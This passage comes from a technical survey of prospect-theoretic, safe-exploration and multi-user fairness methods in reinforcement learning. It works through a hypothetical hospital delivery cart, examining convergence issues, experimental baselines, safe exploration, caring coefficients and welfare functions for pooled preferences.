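The power of 0.88 can also break the argument, as a small counterexample that isn't in the paper shows. Take a state that costs nothing and always leads back to itself. With γ = 0.9, its entry Q must satisfy

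Q = (0.9 × Q)^0.88

The solutions are 0 and 0.9^(0.88/0.12), or about 0.462. A table that starts at 0 stays there, but one that starts at any positive number approaches 0.462, so it assigns a permanent cost to a state where nothing ever happens. After one update, two tables with entries of 0 and 0.01 have entries of 0 and 0.016, so the difference between them has grown.

This happens because the slope of x^0.88, which is 0.88 × x^(−0.12), grows without limit as x approaches 0. The slope is at most 0.88 when x is 1 or more. If every step has a penalty of at least 1 and the table starts without negative entries, the bracket in the definition of CPT-Q never falls below 1. Each update then shrinks differences to at most 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792 of their size. Probability weighting doesn't change this bound, because the weights add up to 1 when all outcomes are on the same side of zero.

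The 2021 experiments use costs of 1 or more, so they avoid the problem as long as the program keeps the goal's entry at 0. This guarantee would not hold if a designer measured the cart's trips in hours, because a one-minute step would have a cost of only 0.017.

Even where the contraction holds, the proof covers only a fixed policy. It shows that the agent can learn the CPT-Q of its current policy, but not that an agent that keeps changing its policy will end up with the best one.

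In *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, Borkar and Chandak (2021) examine what happens when the estimated future reward is passed through an S-shaped curve with no limit on its steepness. The curve exaggerates gains and shrinks losses relative to a reference point, but they don't distort probabilities. They mostly apply the curve to the value of the next state alone, but also consider applying it to the immediate reward plus that value, which is closer to CPT-Q.

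Borkar and Chandak prove that the estimates settle rather than cycle, but where they settle can depend on where they start. Earlier work avoided this by ruling out the combination of steep curves and discount factors close to 1. Borkar and Chandak's theorem assumes curves with a finite slope everywhere, so it doesn't cover the 0.88 power, whose slope is infinite at zero, but the outcome in the counterexample also depends on the starting value.

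Starting values are often chosen for practical reasons. Jin and colleagues set them high to encourage the agent to explore, and ordinary learning later corrects them. If the update has several fixed points, learning may never fully correct them, and they could permanently affect which risks the cart takes.

### Risk at each step or over the whole trip

A good technical reason to apply CPT at every step is that doing so gives a Bellman equation. This equation expresses a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it, which allows an agent to learn from single steps. No such equation is known for the CPT-value of the total cost. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) calls the prospect of finding one "formidable" because the CPT-value isn't convex.

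However, *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that stepwise risk measures can give different values to the same rewards in a different order. This happens with CPT-Q even when there is no risk. If a user waits ten minutes in total, a one-minute delay followed by a nine-minute delay comes to (1 + 9^0.88)^0.88 = 6.17, while the reverse order comes to (9 + 1^0.88)^0.88 = 7.59.

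How the designer divides a route into steps can also change which route the cart takes. With the ramp split into two steps, the algorithm gave 4.21 for the ramp and 4.76 for the lift, so the cart takes the ramp. If the designer records the ramp as one six-minute step, its value rises to 4.84 and the cart takes the lift. When CPT is applied to the total time, as it was for this cart in the previous section, the cart takes the ramp regardless of the number of steps.

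The two approaches also treat repeated risks differently. Suppose a trip needs two lifts and each has a 0.1 chance of being blocked. The true chance that both are blocked is 0.01. A stepwise agent gives this a loss weight of 0.170 × 0.170 = 0.029, and a whole-trip agent gives it w⁻(0.01) = 0.040.

On longer routes, a stepwise agent and a whole-trip agent can err in opposite directions. The chance that at least one of ten lifts is blocked is 0.65. If one blockage makes the delivery late, and only lateness matters, the stepwise agent gives this outcome a weight of 0.85, while the whole-trip agent gives it 0.55. The stepwise agent overweights the small chance of a blockage at each lift, and these errors accumulate. The whole-trip agent weights the overall chance of lateness once, and CPT underweights a loss that is fairly likely.

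*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with betting coupons. A safe bet pays €20 with a 95% chance. A riskier one gains €50 with a 51% chance, loses €5 with a 44% chance and otherwise changes nothing. The risky bet has the higher average payoff, at €23.30 against €19, but the safe one has the higher value under cumulative prospect theory (CPT). With two coupons, applying CPT to the total payoff leads to one safe bet and one risky one, whereas someone who judged each bet separately would choose the safe bet both times.

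The whole trip seems the better unit for a nurse waiting for medicine, since she cares when it arrives and not how the delay was divided between corridors. But the unit is still a choice, and a ward manager might judge a day's deliveries together, which could favour the lift again. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments don't settle which unit to use, because participants judged single gambles.

### Learning from complete trips

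An agent can optimise the CPT-value of the total without a Bellman equation by adjusting its policy directly. Prashanth and colleagues change all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, estimate the CPT-value of the resulting policies from samples, and move the parameters towards the better result. The number of samples needed grows with the number of parameters.

Lepel and Barakat derive a formula for the direction of improvement, which makes better use of each episode:

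gradient = expected value of φ(R) × [sum over steps of the gradient of log π(action taken)]

R is the total reward of an episode, and π is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken. In the standard method φ(R) is just R, so action sequences followed by high rewards become more likely. For a gain, the CPT version uses

φ(R) = integral from 0 to u⁺(R) of w⁺′(chance that the utility of an episode exceeds z) dz

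with a similar term for losses. Here w⁺′ is the slope of the weighting function. An episode's influence therefore depends on how its total compares with the other totals that the same policy produces. The agent runs one batch of complete episodes to estimate that distribution and another to estimate the gradient.

The cart could collect such batches in a real building, because it would only have to finish deliveries and return to the pharmacy as usual, but it might need a great many of them. Halving the remaining gradient takes roughly four times as many policy updates, each based on four times as many trips, so about sixteen times as much driving. The method is also guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, where no small change to the policy gives a first-order improvement, so a very different policy might be better.

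The usual weighting functions need smoothing first, because Lepel and Barakat's proofs require finite slopes that change gradually. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's function is infinitely steep at probability 1, and the formula for losses uses the slope there because every delivery takes some time.

With this objective, the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the ramp takes 5.5 minutes and the lift takes 2 or 10 with equal probability. Counted as losses from zero, the ramp comes to 4.48 and the lift to 4.45. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them lowers the loss to 4.41. But if the toss comes up ramp, the lift now has the lower loss, so the plan works only if the cart takes the ramp anyway.

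The agent may also have to remember how much reward it has collected. For example, a cart that is running late might choose differently at a junction from one that is on time. Lepel and Barakat show that the agent needs to know only the current state, the time step and the total reward so far.

Brihaye and colleagues reach a simpler result for a different class of problems, in which the transition probabilities are known and the agent receives its whole reward on reaching a final state. The agent has no running total to remember, so the best policy can depend on the current state alone, though it may still have to choose at random. Their algorithm finds all the outcome distributions that policies can produce and searches them for the one with the best CPT-value. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the MDP but exponentially with the number of distinct outcomes.

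Brihaye and colleagues' algorithm stops with a known margin of error, unlike learning algorithms that converge only in the limit, so it would be a useful check on learned policies in small test environments. But they note that their technique doesn't cover minimising the cost of reaching a target, which is the task of both the cart and the agents in the 2021 experiments.

### The grid experiments

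Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested their two algorithms against Q-learning on two grids. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the top right. Each move takes it to the intended square with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a different neighbouring square. Ordinary squares have a cost of 1. The smaller grid has one obstacle, with a cost of 5, and the larger has four, with costs of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The discount factor is 0.9.

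After training, they ran each policy 100 times. On the smaller grid, both CPT agents avoided the obstacle in almost every run, sometimes at a higher total cost than the Q-learning agent, which hit it more often. On the larger grid, the average numbers of visits per run were:

| Obstacle | Cost per visit | CPT-SARSA | CPT-Actor-Critic | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.87 | 29.82 |
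| 2 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.03 | 1.42 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Q-learning figures are suspiciously bad for a method that is supposed to minimise average cost. Before discounting, its visits to obstacles cost an average of 491 per run, compared with 64 for CPT-Actor-Critic and 1.8 for CPT-SARSA.

The Q-learning agent's nearly 30 visits to obstacle 1 per run suggest that it hadn't finished learning. Discounting doesn't explain the difference from CPT-SARSA. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking on ordinary squares forever gives a total penalty of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as a single step on obstacle 1, so a fully trained Q-learning agent would gain nothing by entering the obstacle on purpose. It could still slip into it, but CPT-SARSA's result shows that a policy can keep such accidents very rare.

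The CPT agents may also have had more experience than the Q-learning agent, because they take each action N times before an update, while Q-learning takes it once. With N = 10 and the same number of updates, a CPT agent would have made ten times as many moves. Ramasubramanian and colleagues don't report N, the length of training or the exploration rate, and they don't say whether they matched the amount of experience. A fairer baseline would use the same repeated sampling and the same rule for choosing the next state but replace the CPT-value with a plain average, so that any remaining difference would come from CPT.

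Avoiding obstacles isn't distinctively human. Chen also trained an ordinary Q-learning agent on ruin problems like those in the previous section. After 500,000 episodes, it showed the same mix of caution and gambling as the exact solutions. Its estimated values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 when things were improving and 1.00 when they were getting worse.

On the small grid, the CPT agents sometimes took higher-cost routes to avoid an obstacle. This gives some support to the claim that they behave like a person, who might prefer a longer way around. But the experiments had no human participants, so they couldn't test the claim. A direct test would be to estimate each participant's risk parameters from one set of choices, train an agent with those parameters, and check whether it predicts that person's routes on a new grid better than a fully trained agent that minimises average cost.

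## Exploring a place where people also act

In a grid, an agent can hit an obstacle thirty times a run without hurting anyone. A cart in a hospital also has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know, but its mistakes can delay someone's medicine or force someone to jump aside. The simplest learners find out that an action is dangerous by taking it. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a standard agent to collect apples on a simulated platform with no walls. Even in the best case, the agent fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to.

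Suppose the cart's short route runs down a corridor to the lift, and on its first morning the cart knows nothing about either route. A regret bound limits the total number of minutes it can lose while it learns, but sixty lost minutes could mean that sixty patients each wait one minute longer, or that three patients each wait twenty. When the bound grows with the square root of the number of deliveries, as Jin and colleagues' does, the first 25 deliveries can use up half of the loss it allows for 100. People who need something in the first week may therefore wait longer while the cart learns things that mostly benefit later patients.

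The sum leaves out some harms to people. Because both routes average 6 minutes, a patient's 24-minute wait adds nothing to it. A visitor having to jump aside also adds nothing, unless the designer included a penalty for that. The hospital could spare patients by sending the cart on empty runs at night, but the cart would then learn only how long the trip takes when hardly anyone is around.

### When people adapt to the cart

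Jin and colleagues' bound needs a fixed environment, so it no longer applies once staff adapt to the cart. Suppose the corridor has a heavy door that the cart can't open. Passing staff hold it open, and the trip takes 5 minutes, compared with 6 by the ramp. (This version leaves out lift failures.) After 100 trips, the cart's entry for the corridor is −5 and it goes that way every time. By now the staff are tired of squeezing past it and start walking another way. With nobody to hold the door, the trip takes 8 minutes.

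The cart may be slow to notice. With CPT-SARSA's learning rate, the entry here is a plain average of all trips so far. After m slow trips, the average is

(100 × 5 + m × 8) / (100 + m)

This exceeds 6 only after 51 slow trips, which take 102 minutes longer in total than the ramp would have. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the cart would switch after four slow trips, but it would keep overreacting to single bad trips.

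Once the cart switches to the ramp, the staff go back to the corridor, and a trip there would take 5 minutes again. The averaging cart's entry for the corridor is still slightly below −6, so the cart stays on the ramp until three exploratory trips raise the entry above −6. The cart then returns to the corridor, and the staff leave again.

The corridor takes the cart 5 minutes if it seldom goes there and 8 if it goes there often, so there is no single travel time to learn. If the staff would tolerate one delivery in five through the corridor, the cart could use the 6-minute route for the rest and average 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8 minutes, faster than either route alone. The cart's table has no entry for how often it uses a route, so it can't represent this option.

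The designer could add whether staff avoid the corridor to the state. If the next value of that habit depends only on its current value and the cart's latest action, the problem is an MDP again. Real habits probably depend on weeks of trips, so the state would need to include a longer history. To estimate how people react, the cart would also have to drive them out of the corridor and let them return several times.

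### Predicting people, influencing them and changing what they want

A cart that *predicts* people might learn that the corridor fills up when the shift changes at eight, and leave at ten past, without changing what the staff do. A cart that *influences* people changes what they do, for example by beeping until they step aside, though they still want the same things. A cart can learn to influence people without being programmed to. If trips are quicker when it drives straight at people, Q-learning raises the value of doing so.

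An agent can also change what people want, because its past behaviour can shift the CPT reference point against which they judge new outcomes. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* includes a simple rule for this shift: the reference point moves 5% of the way towards each new outcome.

A nurse expects a delivery in 4 minutes and can choose between a ramp that takes 6 minutes and a lift that takes 2 or 10 minutes with equal probability. With the 2021 paper's functions, the lift is worth −1.42 and the ramp −1.84, so she prefers the lift. After the cart takes 10 minutes on each of ten deliveries, the rule puts her reference point at 6.4 minutes. The lift is then worth 0.15 and the ramp 0.45, so she now prefers the ramp.

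If the designer scores the cart by how its deliveries feel to her, the cart could even raise its score by disappointing her early, because later deliveries would then feel better. Fixing her reference point at its original value removes this incentive, but the cart's model of her becomes less accurate as her expectations change. The designer has to decide whether the cart should serve the preferences she had before it arrived or the ones she has now, and more data about her won't settle that.

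### Learners that adapt to each other

When two learners share an environment, each is part of the other's changing surroundings. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* simulates this in seven games in which two players each choose between two actions. It has three kinds of player:

- **The "AI"** is an ordinary Q-learner.
- **The "learning human"** is a Q-learner that applies CPT only when it chooses, with the 1992 parameters and loss aversion.
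- **The "aware human"** knows all the payoffs and doesn't learn. It assumes that the other player will respond to each of its actions in that player's own best interest, and chooses accordingly.

Each pairing played for 50,000 steps, with either no memory or a memory of the last two rounds. The reference point followed a player's own recent payoffs, its opponent's recent payoffs or the values the player expected.

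One of the games, Chicken, resembles a meeting in a narrow corridor. If both players give way, each gets 0. If only one does, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, both get −10. Two aware humans never gave way, so they kept getting −10. Against learners, humans who never gave way benefited, because the learners adapted and let them through.

Prospect theory doesn't explain this result, because the aware human applies CPT's value function without probability weighting, and that function never ranks a smaller payoff above a larger one. A player who wanted only the highest payoff, and made the same assumption about its opponent, would also refuse to give way. The outcome depends on which player adapts. A cart that learns will come to wait for staff who don't give way. If the cart's policy is fixed and the staff can adapt, they will learn to move, much as pedestrians gave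 way to the delivery robots in the street study.

The learning human uses CPT and the AI does not, but neither consistently earned more reward. CPT changed nearly half of the learning human's choices in one game designed to cause trouble for prospect-theory players, more than 7% in some repeated games of Chicken against the AI, and almost none in the prisoner's dilemma. In repeated matching pennies, some learning humans chose one action nine times as often as the other, yet rewards stayed about even. The largest gap was a 10% advantage for the AI.

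The paper is inconsistent about Chicken without memory. It reports in its detailed results that the learning human beats the AI under two of the three reference points, but says in its closing remarks on the game that the learning human struggled.

No people took part in these simulations. A nurse who met the cart twenty times a day would need almost seven years to reach 50,000 encounters, so the hospital may learn more from her first hundred encounters than from the behavior that two programs eventually settle into.

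### Asking before acting

An agent can avoid some dangerous attempts by asking people about them first. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that does this in three steps:

1. Train a model of the environment on records of earlier behaviour, so that it can predict what would follow an action.
2. Use this model to invent behaviours, and ask the user to label each moment as good, neutral or unsafe. Fit a reward model to the labels, and repeat until the user is satisfied.
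3. Let the agent plan with both models and act in the real environment.

To choose what to ask about, the method looks for a behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is how likely the behaviour is under the environment model, and J(τ) measures how useful it would be to ask about it. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, which favour behaviours for which several copies of the reward model give different predictions, behaviours with a high predicted reward, behaviours with a low one, and behaviours unlike any the user has labelled. Asking about behaviours with a high predicted reward helps to expose errors that the agent would otherwise exploit. A large λ keeps the questions realistic, but it could also mean that the agent never asks the nurse what the cart should do in a rare event such as a fire alarm.

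Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a navigation task with simulated users, deliberately starting training far from a trap and testing close to it. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Agents that asked only about behaviour they had tried had almost no chance to learn about the trap, and they failed 75% of the time. The experiment shows the benefit of asking about places the agent hasn't visited, but 75% isn't a typical failure rate because the task was designed to hide the trap during training.

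The agent needs a model of the environment before it can ask people anything. In these experiments, the data for that model came mostly from random actions, which could be unsafe in a real building. Reddy and colleagues reply that the agent can reuse the model for many later tasks, so it needs to explore only once and can do so before it learns what anyone wants.

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the random actions with human ones. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform while trying to stay on it. Drawing curves to show how much reward the agent should get at each moment of 700 invented clips took another 10 hours. Training the new agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training the standard agent, and contractors' mistakes caused all of them. But the new agent collected an average of two of the three apples, while the standard agent collected all three.

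A single contractor drew the curves in each of the two rounds, following instructions about what to reward. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn a given standard fairly safely, but it doesn't test whether the agent can find out what several people want. The method also relies on people recognising danger in time. As Rahtz and colleagues note, a robot that holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor gives no warning before it drops the cup.

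To do the same for the hospital cart, porters could steer it by remote control for a few weeks. The resulting model would describe how staff behaved during those weeks and would become inaccurate if they later started avoiding the corridor.

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) use no environment model in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. They draw their questions from existing records and then learn a policy offline. This requires no new exploration, but the questions can cover only behaviour in those records.

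### Counting the cost to other people

An agent that understands its user perfectly may still harm everyone else. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the agent a share of what happens to others:

new reward = α₁ × own reward + sum over other agents i of αᵢ × expected reward of agent i

They call the α's "caring coefficients". In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory that had only one key. The first agent learned, while the second followed a fixed policy. With α₁ = 1, the results were:

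| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90, so it is worthwhile once the weight α₂ is above 1/90. A very small weight is enough to prevent the worst outcome here. Letting the second agent go first loses the first agent another 8 points and saves the second 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ is above 1.

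Giving someone a large weight can also cause harm. In another example, the agent cares ten times as much about someone with a garden as about itself. It gives up 50 points to build a fence around the garden, and a third agent then has to take a longer path. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but doesn't reward it for helping them.

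If each trip down the hospital corridor saves the cart 1 minute but makes four people take a half-minute detour, the cart should use the ramp when the weight it puts on their time is above 0.5. To work this out, it has to know about the detours, which start only after weeks of trips. The method of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assumes that other agents follow fixed policies, so it doesn't cover staff who gradually learn to avoid the cart. The method also needs a probability distribution over what other people value. They leave open where this would come from and how to compare rewards that different people measure on different scales.

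Setting the agent's weight on its own reward to zero may not help either. In a driving experiment, *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) asked participants whether an automated car had been considerate of their goals. Among cars that gave some weight to their own reward, the more selfish ones seemed less considerate. But participants gave the lowest rating to the car that served only the human's reward. It didn't change lanes even when it was free to, and its actions seemed random. A cart that only tried to keep out of the way might be just as hard to walk past.

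### Limiting harm during learning

With caring coefficients, enough saved minutes can outweigh any harm. Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises reward while keeping the expected amount of harm below a limit. For example, the hospital might let the cart miss the nurse's ten-minute deadline on at most 5% of deliveries. Deliveries by the original lift are late 10% of the time, so the cart could use the lift for half of its deliveries. The limit doesn't determine who gets the late deliveries, since the cart could take the lift for every delivery to one ward and the ramp for every delivery to another.

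A cart that is still learning doesn't have the 10% figure. To show with 95% confidence that the lift fails less than 5% of the time would take 59 trips in a row without a blockage, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. If the limit applies from the first day, the cart needs information from another source to justify those trips.

According to Rahtz and colleagues, some safe-exploration methods require advance knowledge of every unsafe state, or assume that similar states carry similar risks. Others must be given a programmed rule that detects violations, a safe policy to start from, extra training tasks or a separate system that evaluates each action. Most try to reduce unsafe behaviour rather than rule it out. The stricter methods they describe include one in which a person blocks unsafe actions during training, and another that starts with a trivially safe policy and slowly widens it.

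The hospital could use the ramp as its safe starting policy if everyone accepts a six-minute trip, including the clerk who has only five minutes. A porter with a stop button could block dangerous actions but would have to follow the cart around.

Learning from stored feedback avoids live accidents during training, but *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) describes safety as a remaining critical challenge for agents that learn from stored preferences.

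### Practising without the people

People can usually give only a little feedback, while an agent may need thousands of practice rounds. *Learning Preferences Without Interaction for Cooperative AI* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore alternates between training the agent on stored human preferences and having it practise online without the people, to recover its ability to cope with situations outside the stored data. The paper reports strong results for several styles of preference in a test based on Overcooked, a game in which players cook together.

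In *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, Liu, Fu and colleagues carry out the two stages once, in order. They take a game agent that has already learned online to score well, then adapt it to human preferences using a small amount of stored data.

In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask people for feedback at most five times during training. The agents practise, then pause while a person watches and comments on recordings of their play. A language model turns the comments into rewards. For example, if someone says the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion, that agent gets a penalty that grows with its distance from the onion. The method reduces the influence of poor advice, though it assumes that the person initially plays better than the agents.

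Ward staff could comment on recordings of the cart in the same way, without standing in the corridor while it learns. But somebody would first have to build the practice environment, which raises the same problem as the simulator for CPT-SARSA. This environment would need simulated staff as well as a lift, and the simulated staff would adapt to the cart only in ways their designer had thought of.

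The real staff would start adapting to the cart on the day it arrived, after most of its training was over. The cart's delivery times won't show whether people are taking detours to avoid it, so the hospital could record staff walking routes and times before that day and again some weeks later.

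## Choosing one policy for several people

The nurse and the clerk want different routes, but choosing one for both isn't hard. The lift meets each person's deadline 90% of the time, while the ramp always meets hers and never his. The lift has the higher total and is also better for whoever is worse off. The cart could follow a separate policy for each person, but some decisions, such as when it sets out on a shared round, affect everyone.

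Suppose three wards share the cart and the hospital must pick one of three timetables for it. The table shows the share of each ward's deliveries that arrive in time, and three ways to combine those shares:

| Timetable | Surgery | Maternity | Dialysis | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | **2.0** | 0.090 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | **0.216** | 0.4 |
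| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.180 | **0.5** |

A welfare function turns several users' values into one number to maximise. If Vᵢ is the value of a policy to user i, and there are n users, the common welfare functions are:

- **Sum:** V₁ + … + Vₙ. It picks timetable A.
- **Nash welfare:** V₁ × … × Vₙ. It picks B.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the values. It picks C.
- **Generalised Gini:** w₁ × lowest value + w₂ × second lowest + … + wₙ × highest, where the weights add up to 1 and never increase from one to the next.

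The generalised Gini function can pick any of the three timetables, depending on the weights. Equal weights give the same choice as the sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest value gives the same choice as the minimum. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the lowest, middle and highest values, B wins with 0.56, against 0.55 for C and 0.52 for A. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, C wins.

### Comparing one person's value with another's

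Using the sum means assuming that a gain of 0.1 is worth the same to every ward. Using the minimum means assuming that the hospital can tell which ward is worse off. The Gini function requires both assumptions. The product requires neither, but it requires a meaningful zero for each ward.

Changing the units for one ward can therefore change the choice. Suppose the hospital decides that a late delivery is ten times as serious for Dialysis and multiplies that ward's values by 10. The sum now picks C, with a total of 6.2. The minimum switches from C to A, because Dialysis no longer looks badly off. Nash welfare still picks B, because all three products become ten times as large. If the hospital instead adds 1 to each of Dialysis's values, the sum still picks A, but the product switches from B to A.

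The position of zero is a particular problem for users with CPT-values, because every trip may count as a loss and so have a negative value. If one route is worth −4.84 to each of two users and another is worth −5.60 to each, the products are 23.4 and 31.4, so maximising the product would select the route they both like less. One remedy is to multiply the users' gains over a fallback, such as having no cart. The hospital then has to choose a fallback for each ward.

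Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue from four conditions for ranking policies by the product of the users' values, called Nash welfare. A policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher. Swapping the users' names must not change the ranking. If one policy ranks between two others, some blend of those two must rank equal to it. The ranking of two policies must depend only on the ratio between their values for each user. They prove that if every state has at least four actions, only Nash welfare, or an increasing function of it, meets all four conditions.

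The condition about ratios excludes the sum, the Gini function and the minimum. It also leads to trade-offs that a hospital might reject. Under the product, doubling Dialysis's share from 0.1 to 0.2 exactly makes up for halving Surgery's from 1.0 to 0.5. The minimum also fails the first condition, because it ignores improvements for anyone but the worst-off user. The product fails it too when somebody's value is zero, because nothing done for the others can then raise the product.

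Mandal and Gan also prove that the policy with the highest product gives each user at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy with the highest minimum. At the highest product, if the agent may randomise between policies, every alternative satisfies

V₁(alternative)/V₁(Nash) + … + Vₙ(alternative)/Vₙ(Nash) ≤ n

The ratios add up to at most n and none is negative, so no single ratio can exceed n. For C compared with B, they add up to 0.67 + 1 + 1.25 = 2.92, just below the limit of 3. Dialysis gets 0.4 under B, which is 80% of the 0.5 it would get under C and well above the guaranteed third.

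### Pooling everyone's feedback

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference learning, to train language models. The usual method pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward function to them. It has no explicit welfare function, so how it settles disagreements is a by-product of the fitting.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with two equally large groups, one valuing three options at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other at 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle option is a compromise, but every comparison in the pooled data comes out even, so the reward model scores all three options equally. If the system keeps the groups' answers apart, maximising either the product or the minimum of the two groups' values selects the compromise. Maximising the sum doesn't, because every option totals 1. Tossing a coin between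 the extremes would also give each group 0.5 on average, but Zhong and colleagues consider only deterministic policies here.

Pooling also gives more influence to people who answer more often. Suppose each ward always chooses the timetable that is better for it. If all the wards answer equally often, two-thirds of the comparisons favour A over B and two-thirds favour A over C, so the pooled model picks A. If Dialysis answers three times as often as each of the other wards, 60% of the comparisons go against A.

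Weighting the groups equally removes that advantage but doesn't restore the lost information. Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 users in three clusters with different preferences, some of whom gave twice as many comparisons as others. They tried pooling the data with equal weight for each comparison, then for each user. Both versions fell well short of the best Nash welfare even with thousands of comparisons per user, while the method that kept users' preferences separate did better at every sample size.

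### Learning a fair policy in an unknown environment

Ordinary Q-learning can maximise the sum, because adding up the users' rewards at each step gives a single reward. Taking the minimum reward at each step doesn't work in the same way. Suppose the first of two deliveries gives a reward of 1 to Surgery only, and the second gives 1 to Maternity only. Each ward ends with a value of 1, so the minimum value is 1. But the minimum reward at each step is 0, and adding those up gives 0.

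Mandal and Gan's planner instead works with the probability of taking each action in each state at each step. These probabilities determine every user's expected total, and the planner applies the welfare function to the totals. To learn in an unknown environment, the agent repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from past episodes.
2. Find the range of probabilities that are consistent with the data.
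3. Choose the policy with the highest welfare under the most favourable probabilities in that range.
4. Follow it for one episode and update the estimates.

If the agent is too optimistic about a route, it tries that route and gets the data to correct its mistake. The regret now counts lost welfare instead of lost reward. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Mandal and Gan prove these bounds:

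| Welfare function | Regret grows no faster than | In the worst case, regret is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | n × H^(n+1) × S√(AK) | n × (H/2)^n × √(SAK) |
| Minimum | H² × S√(AK) | √(HSAK) |
| Generalised Gini | H² × S√(AK) | √(HSAK) |

These theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, fixed transition probabilities, and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. In the main analysis, the agent knows every user's reward function, though an appendix extends the method to unknown rewards. The lower bound for Nash welfare also requires that there be enough episodes and that they be long enough.

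#### Why the product grows exponentially

A user can collect up to H over an episode, so the product for n users can be as high as H^n. The product multiplies an error in one user's value by the values of all the others. If an episode has 20 deliveries to each ward, timetable B gives the wards 18, 12 and 8 on-time deliveries, with a product of 1,728. If the agent has overestimated each figure by 0.5, the true product is about 1,509, so the estimate is off by about 219. The minimum is off by only 0.5, and it would be off by no more than that even if a hundred wards shared the cart.

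Much of this growth depends on the units. If the hospital divides each user's total by H, the product can't exceed 1. The upper bound becomes n × H × S√(AK), and the lower bound becomes n√(SAK)/2^n, which eventually shrinks as users are added. In the example behind the lower bound, one action is more likely to lead to a good state, by a small margin Δ. Not choosing it loses roughly a fraction 2nΔ of the best product, so the relative loss grows in proportion to the number of users.

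The lower bound therefore leaves open whether the cart needs exponentially more trips to find a good compromise, and so does the upper bound. If ten users each have a value of 0.5 after dividing by H, the best product is about 0.001. A bound on the error in the product is useful only if it is smaller than that, which could require a very large number of episodes.

#### What the minimum guarantees

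When the objective is the minimum of the wards' values, the regret bound also limits each ward's total shortfall from the best achievable minimum during learning, because no ward's value is below the minimum. A regret bound for the sum doesn't limit each ward's shortfall in this way, because gains for Surgery can offset losses for Dialysis.

The result depends on whether the hospital looks for the worst-off ward in each episode or over the whole period. If the cart serves Surgery one day and Maternity the next, one ward gets nothing each day, but both get the same service over a month. Mandal and Gan also analyse regret over the whole period, using an algorithm that shifts weight towards users who have been doing badly. Its regret bound is lower by a factor of H and holds when the number of users is at most S²A/log A.

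Neither version covers users who judge a whole trip by its CPT-value. That value depends on the full distribution of total trip times, and the probability of each action at each step isn't enough to determine that distribution.

### Learning from comparisons with known authors

A hospital may have only records of which of two deliveries somebody preferred, rather than a numerical reward function for each ward. Zhong and colleagues study how to learn a shared policy from such records when the agent knows who made each comparison. The records are more sensitive when they include names.

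They use Tung and colleagues' formula for people's answers, with β set to 1 and a separate reward function for each user. Each reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed and noise, plus a constant. Each user's weights are a different combination of the same r underlying patterns, where r is much smaller than d. One user's comparisons therefore help the agent learn about the others.

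The agent estimates each user's weights and finds the range that is consistent with the data. It then gives each policy the lowest welfare it could have within that range, and picks the policy with the highest score. This pessimism keeps it from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it. With m comparisons from each of n users, Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the welfare loss is at most of the order of

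C × √[(r² + d × r² × log d / n + log(n/δ)) / m]

C is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy poorly. Quadrupling the number of comparisons from each user halves the loss. Adding users reduces the middle term because they provide more data on the shared patterns. The theorem assumes that the users' preferences vary enough to reveal all those patterns, that the comparisons cover every direction of the features, that m is much larger than d, and that everyone answers honestly.

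The same bound holds for the sum, the minimum and Nash welfare. It doesn't grow exponentially for Nash welfare because Zhong and colleagues use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product. They also assume that all values stay above zero. The geometric mean is very sensitive to errors near zero. For two users with values of 1 and 0, an error of 0.01 in the second value changes the geometric mean by 0.1.

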